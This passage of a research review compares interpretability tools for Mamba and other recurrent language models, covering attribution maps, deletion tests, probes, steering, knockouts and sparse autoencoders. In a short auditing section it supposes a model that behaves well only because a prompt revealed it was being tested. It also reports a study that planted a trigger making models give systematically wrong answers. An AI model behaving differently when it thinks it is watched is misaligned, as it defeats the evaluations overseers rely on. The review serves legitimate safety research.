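Each group reports that its own method performs best. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues deleted parts of the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On Vision Mamba, MambaLRP scored 4.715, Mamba-Attribution 2.676 and a random ranking about zero. MambaLRP also led on four text datasets at three model sizes, but for those tests the group had to write its own version of Ali's method because no code was available.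 Ali and colleagues replied with a segmentation test, in which their method scored 54.24 and MambaLRP 49.98.

Ali's deletion tests measure whether the model still picks the right class, which changes only when another class overtakes it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues track the predicted class's score, which can register smaller effects. Segmentation is a weaker test of faithfulness than either, because a map scores better if it covers the whole object. MambaLRP tends to produce sparse maps, such as one that emphasises an elephant's tusks. In another image, it highlighted a watermark that had influenced the prediction. That map would lose marks on a segmentation test for highlighting something outside the object, even though an auditor would want to know about the watermark.

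On this evidence, MambaLRP is more faithful than the first paper's method. Neither group compared MambaLRP with the whole-block matrix from the second paper, so it is still unclear which approach is more faithful when the best version of each is used.

### Later methods for vision models

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, argue that state-space models such as Mamba have no attention matrices to inspect, and propose measuring how strongly each input influences the state instead. Their first formula multiplies the retention factors between a patch and the final state, much as the implicit attention matrix does, but leaves out the readout $C$. The resulting heatmaps mostly highlighted the corners of the image, where the scans begin and end, because the product shrinks with distance.

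They call this an artefact, since their classifiers average the outputs at all positions and never use the final state directly. Their revised score measures influence on that average. Ali and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Vision Mamba, where patches near the classification token had the most influence. That bias may well be real, because the classifier uses that token. Whether the product of retention factors is informative therefore depends on which outputs the rest of the network uses.

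LaTIM, an ACL 2025 method, still uses language-style maps of how tokens interact inside Mamba. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) make a different objection to the earlier work, that MambaLRP freezes the quantities that control the state. MambaLIFT runs the model on the image and on a reference image, such as random noise, and divides the difference in the class score among the tokens. It credits a token for changing what the state keeps as well as for what it writes to the state. In the worked example, a reference that blanks only the second token would give that token 1.8 for its direct contribution and −0.45 for shrinking the first token's, and the total matches the actual change of 1.35.

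Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT on 1,000 held-out images with two sizes of VMamba, another vision model. MambaLIFT clearly beat MambaLRP when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour. The lead disappeared when they used a blurred version of the image instead. The two methods were then equivalent on the larger model, and on the smaller one they showed only that MambaLIFT was no worse. They did not test implicit attention maps, but their result is a reason for caution about all the deletion scores above, because the way pixels are hidden can affect whether one method beats another.

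They also found that a correct total is weak evidence of a correct explanation. When they planted four errors in their code, one did not change the total.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps with recordings of where people looked. On natural images, the maps covered almost the same areas as the gaze data, but their intensities barely correlated with it. Even a close match would show only that a map looks sensible to people, not that it explains the model's output, because a model may rely on things that people ignore.

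### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over attention maps is older than Mamba. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text models with an attention layer on top. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They also found that very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. The same thing can happen in the worked example, where the first and third tokens both have the value 1. Moving the first token's weight of 0.45 to the third changes the map but leaves the output at 4.25.

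Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one input at a time, with the rest of the model held fixed, so no trained model had to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce alternative weights, and the results varied between datasets. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention may offer a plausible account of a prediction without being the only faithful one.

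Ali's two papers cite the objection but don't try to refute it. Ali and colleagues answer that attention has been widely used to explain transformers anyway, and Zimerman and colleagues concede that it "is not inherently explainable". Both papers rely on their test results instead. That is a reasonable defence of rollout and Mamba-Attribution as tools, since both do more than display raw weights and both can fail a deletion test. But it doesn't address the fact that changing a token also changes the weights, a problem MambaLRP shares.

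### What a deletion score would tell an auditor

Suppose a safety auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because a phrase in the prompt revealed that it was being tested. A good deletion score means that, across many examples, the method tends to rank inputs higher when removing them changes the output, so its maps are a good way to choose which phrases to investigate. But the score is an average over ordinary photographs or exam questions, and the maps may be less reliable for the auditor's transcript if it differs from those examples.

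If the phrase made the model less likely to misbehave, its contribution to the misbehaviour is negative, and Mamba-Attribution may set that contribution to zero. The auditor's map of the bad action could then show no sign of the phrase. Discarding negative values raised the segmentation score from 48.71 to 54.24, so a developer who chose the method by that score would choose the version that hides such phrases. MambaLRP's signed scores are better suited to this question.

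Model size is another limit. The largest language models in these tests have 2.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has a thousand times as many. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified their method on much larger models. The tests also score single answers, but an auditor may need to explain a decision a model reached over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

An example from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues shows both why a map is useful and why scoring it by deletion can mislead. They hid a passkey, 6300, in a long text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the correct passkey, but MambaLRP traced the answer to the room number. A test of the answer alone would have missed this. Yet deleting the room number might not change the answer, because the model could use the real passkey instead, and the map would then score poorly even though it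 was correct. Changing the room number to 6400 would be a more direct check, because an answer of 6400 would show that the model had used that sentence.

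## Which other transformer tools work on recurrent models?

An attribution map shows which parts of an input mattered. To find out what information a model stores, or how it turns an input into an answer, researchers use other tools, most of which they developed on transformers. Whether such a tool works on a recurrent model depends largely on which part of the model it uses. Both kinds of model have a residual stream, so tools that read it need little or no change. Tools that cut connections between tokens need a substitute for the attention matrix, and Ali's rewriting provides one. Transformers have nothing like the recurrent state, so researchers have had to design new tools for it.

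### Reading and steering the residual stream

In an early test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) mainly compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset.

One of their tools was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream as it generates text. They used two-way multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other did not. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two answers. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of choosing the answer that showed the behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for "survival instinct", and 0.2 in the transformer, for hallucination. Because these are different behaviours, the two figures don't measure a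 gap between the architectures on either one. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. At 7 billion parameters, the recurrent model RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more steadily as the steering got stronger.

The tuned lens also transferred to Mamba and RWKV. It uses a small trained linear map for each layer to turn the residual stream into a prediction of the next token, which shows how the prediction develops across layers. In both models the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. Mamba's earliest layers decoded to the current input token rather than the next one, because Mamba uses the same table to encode and decode tokens.

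The test closest to a safety audit used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the probes could pick out the correct answers to hard Bob questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Six probing methods averaged 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on the transformer.

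Despite these averages, the probes failed on some tasks. On squaring, the Mamba probes averaged 0.50, although the model itself scored 0.77 on the hard questions when Alice was in the prompt. The probes therefore missed some relevant knowledge in the model. The transformer probes did no better on that task, so recurrence doesn't seem to be the cause. The experiment also used a planted habit with a known trigger, which is easier to study than a model that hides knowledge without being deliberately trained to.

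Ali's later work on copying errors also covers both architectures. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024; EACL 2026) studied prompts that teach a task by example. One such prompt maps "New York" to 2 and "Lyon" to 1, the number of vowels in each, and leaves "Florida" for the model to complete. A model that answers 2 or 1 has copied an answer from the examples instead of working out the correct one, 3.

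To find the neurons responsible, Ali and colleagues increased each neuron's weight from zero to its trained value in 20 steps and added up how strongly these changes affected the gap in probability between the copied answers and the right one. They then removed the highest-scoring neurons by setting their weights to zero. They did this in only one block of the model and removed at most 10% of the neurons in the chosen layer. They selected the neurons using only vowel-counting prompts, but removing them also helped on other tasks. With one example in the prompt, OPT-350M, a small transformer, improved from 24% to 51% accuracy at converting letters to upper case. Removing the same number of random neurons resulted in 23% accuracy.

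In transformers, Ali and his colleagues removed copying neurons from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Mamba has no such layers, so they instead removed neurons from the projection at the start of each block, which reads the residual stream and feeds both the S6 layer and the gate. They report gains across Mamba models of several sizes, with only rare and slight losses. However, they compared this with removing random neurons only in transformers, so the evidence that Mamba has specific copying neurons is weaker.

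### Cutting paths between tokens

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) inserted false facts into Mamba 2.8B by making a small change to any one of three weight matrices in a block. Edits in a range of early to middle layers scored well on a combined test of whether the model gave the new fact, still gave it when the prompt was reworded, and kept its answers about similar facts unchanged.

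Attention knockout, unlike weight editing, requires an attention matrix. In transformers, researchers cut the connection between two tokens by setting the attention weight between them to zero, then see how the answer changes. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did the same with Ali's implicit attention matrix in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. This is the clearest use so far of Ali's result to study a mechanism.

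They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the model must gather information about the subject, Beats Music, at the last token, "by". They set the weights from chosen tokens to the last token to zero in nine consecutive layers, then recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They moved this window of layers through the model to find the depth at which each connection mattered. The test used 672 facts that all the main models got right.

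Cutting a connection this way doesn't change the retention factors, so a knockout in Mamba removes what a token contributed to the output but not the token's effect on what the state retained.

| Connection cut | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to last token | Large drop in later middle layers | Large drop in later middle layers | Large drop in later middle layers |
| Relation words ("is owned by") to last token | Large drop in early layers | Drop, then a rise, in later layers | Drop, then a rise, in later layers |
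| First token to last token | Large drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token to itself | Little effect | Drop, then a sharp rise, in later layers | Little effect |

The subject's path to the last token was the same in every model, including the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, but the other paths differed. Because softmax weights must add up to 1, transformers have to put their attention somewhere, and they often put a lot of it on the first token. Mamba's weights have no such constraint, which is consistent with it not depending on the first token.

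Oddly, cutting the last token's connection to itself in Mamba's final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues did not explain why. They acknowledged that cutting a connection puts the model in a state it would not normally be in, so the rise doesn't prove that this connection usually lowers the probability of the right answer.

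Endy and colleagues also ran an experiment on Mamba that has no direct equivalent in an ordinary transformer. Each Mamba channel has a learned decay rate, so they could compare the slowest-decaying third with the fastest. Cutting the subject's connection in only the slow third had almost the same effect as cutting it in all channels, while cutting it in the fast third did little. The slow channels therefore seem to carry the facts from the subject to the end of the prompt.

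In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) adapted an automatic circuit-finding tool to Mamba-370M. They partly worked out how the model picks which person in a sentence receives an object. Layer 39 was a bottleneck, and its convolution moved each name one position forward before the S6 layer stored it.

That shift is a problem for knockouts that use only the S6 matrix. If the convolution has moved information about a name to the next position, cutting the name's own column doesn't remove it. In the prompts that Endy and colleagues used, the position after the subject usually holds a relation word. Some of Mamba's apparent reliance on relation words could therefore be reliance on subject information that the convolution moved there. Endy and colleagues did not test this, and they list the convolution among the parts their method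 can't explain. A knockout in the whole-block matrix of Zimerman and colleagues, which includes the convolution, could test this.

### Looking inside the recurrent state

The simplest way to adapt a transformer tool to a recurrent model's state is to apply the same calculation to the state. Paulo and colleagues computed steering vectors from the state instead of the residual stream. For open-ended writing, they added the vector once, just before the response, because the state carries it forward. A vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" led RWKV to tell a story in French about a dog. On the multiple-choice tests, steering both the state and the residual stream changed behaviour only slightly more than steering just one.

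Steering can change what a state does without showing what it contains. To find out what a transformer's internal activity contains, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to split that activity into many features, few of them active at once. An ordinary SAE's features are vectors. In Gated DeltaNet, however, each token writes a matrix to the state, made by multiplying a key by a value. A 128-by-128 state has 16,384 entries, but a single write is determined by 256 numbers, 128 for the key and 128 for the value. WriteSAE, which Young published in May 2026, learns features that are also a key multiplied by a value, so one feature can replace one write.

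Young tested this by replacing one of the model's own writes with the strongest active learned feature. For comparison, Young also tried deleting the write and replacing it with a random feature. Young measured the damage with KL divergence, which shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the learned feature did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of three layers.

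Deletion is an easy method to beat, though. In layer 9, the median damage was 0.40 for the feature and 1.09 for deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 the feature did more than 70% as much damage as deletion. The features are much better than random ones, but they are often poor substitutes for what the model wrote.

The method also carried over unevenly to other models. Its success rate was 88.1% on Mamba-2-370M, with features reshaped to match that model's simpler writes, but only 45.3% on RWKV-7. On one head of Qwen3.5-4B, the feature beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. The SAE for the 4B model had reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so this standard check did not predict the failure. Young attributes the failure to the training objective, which rewards reconstructing the whole state rather than matching individual writes.

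Features were still useful in another layer of a 4B model. Amplifying those most active at the ends of sentences reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. A similar intervention in the head where the replacement test had failed did not change how often the model used capitalised words.

When Young retrained the SAE from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the individual features recurred, although the number of features in each of two broad classes stayed similar. An auditor who found a worrying feature with one SAE could not expect to find it again after retraining the SAE, even though the model had not changed.

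*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, June 2026) found a related problem in Mamba-2 without using an SAE. Each Mamba-2 head has a gate that sets how strongly a token writes to the state, and some gates open especially wide at boundaries such as the start of a text or a line break. Jiang and Zhang selected 254 heads in Mamba-2 2.7B in two ways, first by taking heads that responded to the start of a text but to no other boundary they checked, and then by taking those with the strongest activation. Only 13 heads were in both sets.

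Silencing either set badly damaged the model's predictions just after the start of a text. The average loss was 1.70 nats higher for the first set and 2.40 nats higher for the second than when random heads were silenced. The correct token therefore typically received about 18% or 9%, respectively, of the probability it had with random heads silenced. A researcher who used only one selection method would have found heads that matter but could easily have mistaken them for the only ones.

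The gate activity used to find the heads was also a poor guide to how they worked. Changing the gate's input in the first set raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output raised it by up to 7.3. Silencing the output also reduced the model's success at finding a planted item in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 to none, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 30.

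Jiang and Zhang suggest that this happens because all the channels in a Mamba-2 head share one gate. They recommend rechecking earlier results by Sharma's and Ali's groups, but those groups studied the original Mamba, where each channel has its own gate. In that model, Jiang and Zhang found that the selected channels did carry the effect. If their explanation is right, their concern is more relevant to Gated DeltaNet, which also has one gate per head. Kimi K3's variant, which has a separate decay for each key channel, might have less of the problem, but Jiang and Zhang didn't test either architecture.

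In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to use the state's structure to improve performance. They used Ali's matrix to weight the states at different tokens, looked for components that varied strongly with the input, and multiplied those components by 2 or 5 in one layer. They report an average gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

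Their evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weaker than that figure suggests. In Mamba-130M they amplified most of the layer, 590 of its 768 components. In their comparison of layers, steering the chosen layer gave 72.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, the same score as without steering. The gains they report for Mamba are also inconsistent, because the average (23.32%) is higher than the largest (17.5%). The work shows that researchers can build on Ali's matrix, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

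### The 2026 survey's verdict

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers have adapted several transformer tools to other architectures "with varying success". They cite both of Ali's implicit-attention papers among early signs that some findings about transformers may hold for neural networks more generally. They leave open how recurrent states store and update information, and how to trace cause and effect from one state update to the next.

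The evidence supports this cautious verdict, though the tools' success has varied fairly predictably. Probes worked at least as well on Mamba as on a matched transformer, and the most serious failures involved the recurrent state. Mamba Knockout only partly supports the idea that findings generalize across models, because the models had only the subject's path in common. Not every failure is due to recurrence. Barez and colleagues list features that change between training runs as a known problem of SAEs, so WriteSAE may have inherited that weakness from the general method.

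WriteSAE, which the survey's section on other architectures doesn't discuss, begins to trace effects through the recurrent state. Young derived a formula for how changing one write to the state alters the scores of later tokens. In one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects for a typical feature. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, its predictions were less accurate than using the average effect for every case.
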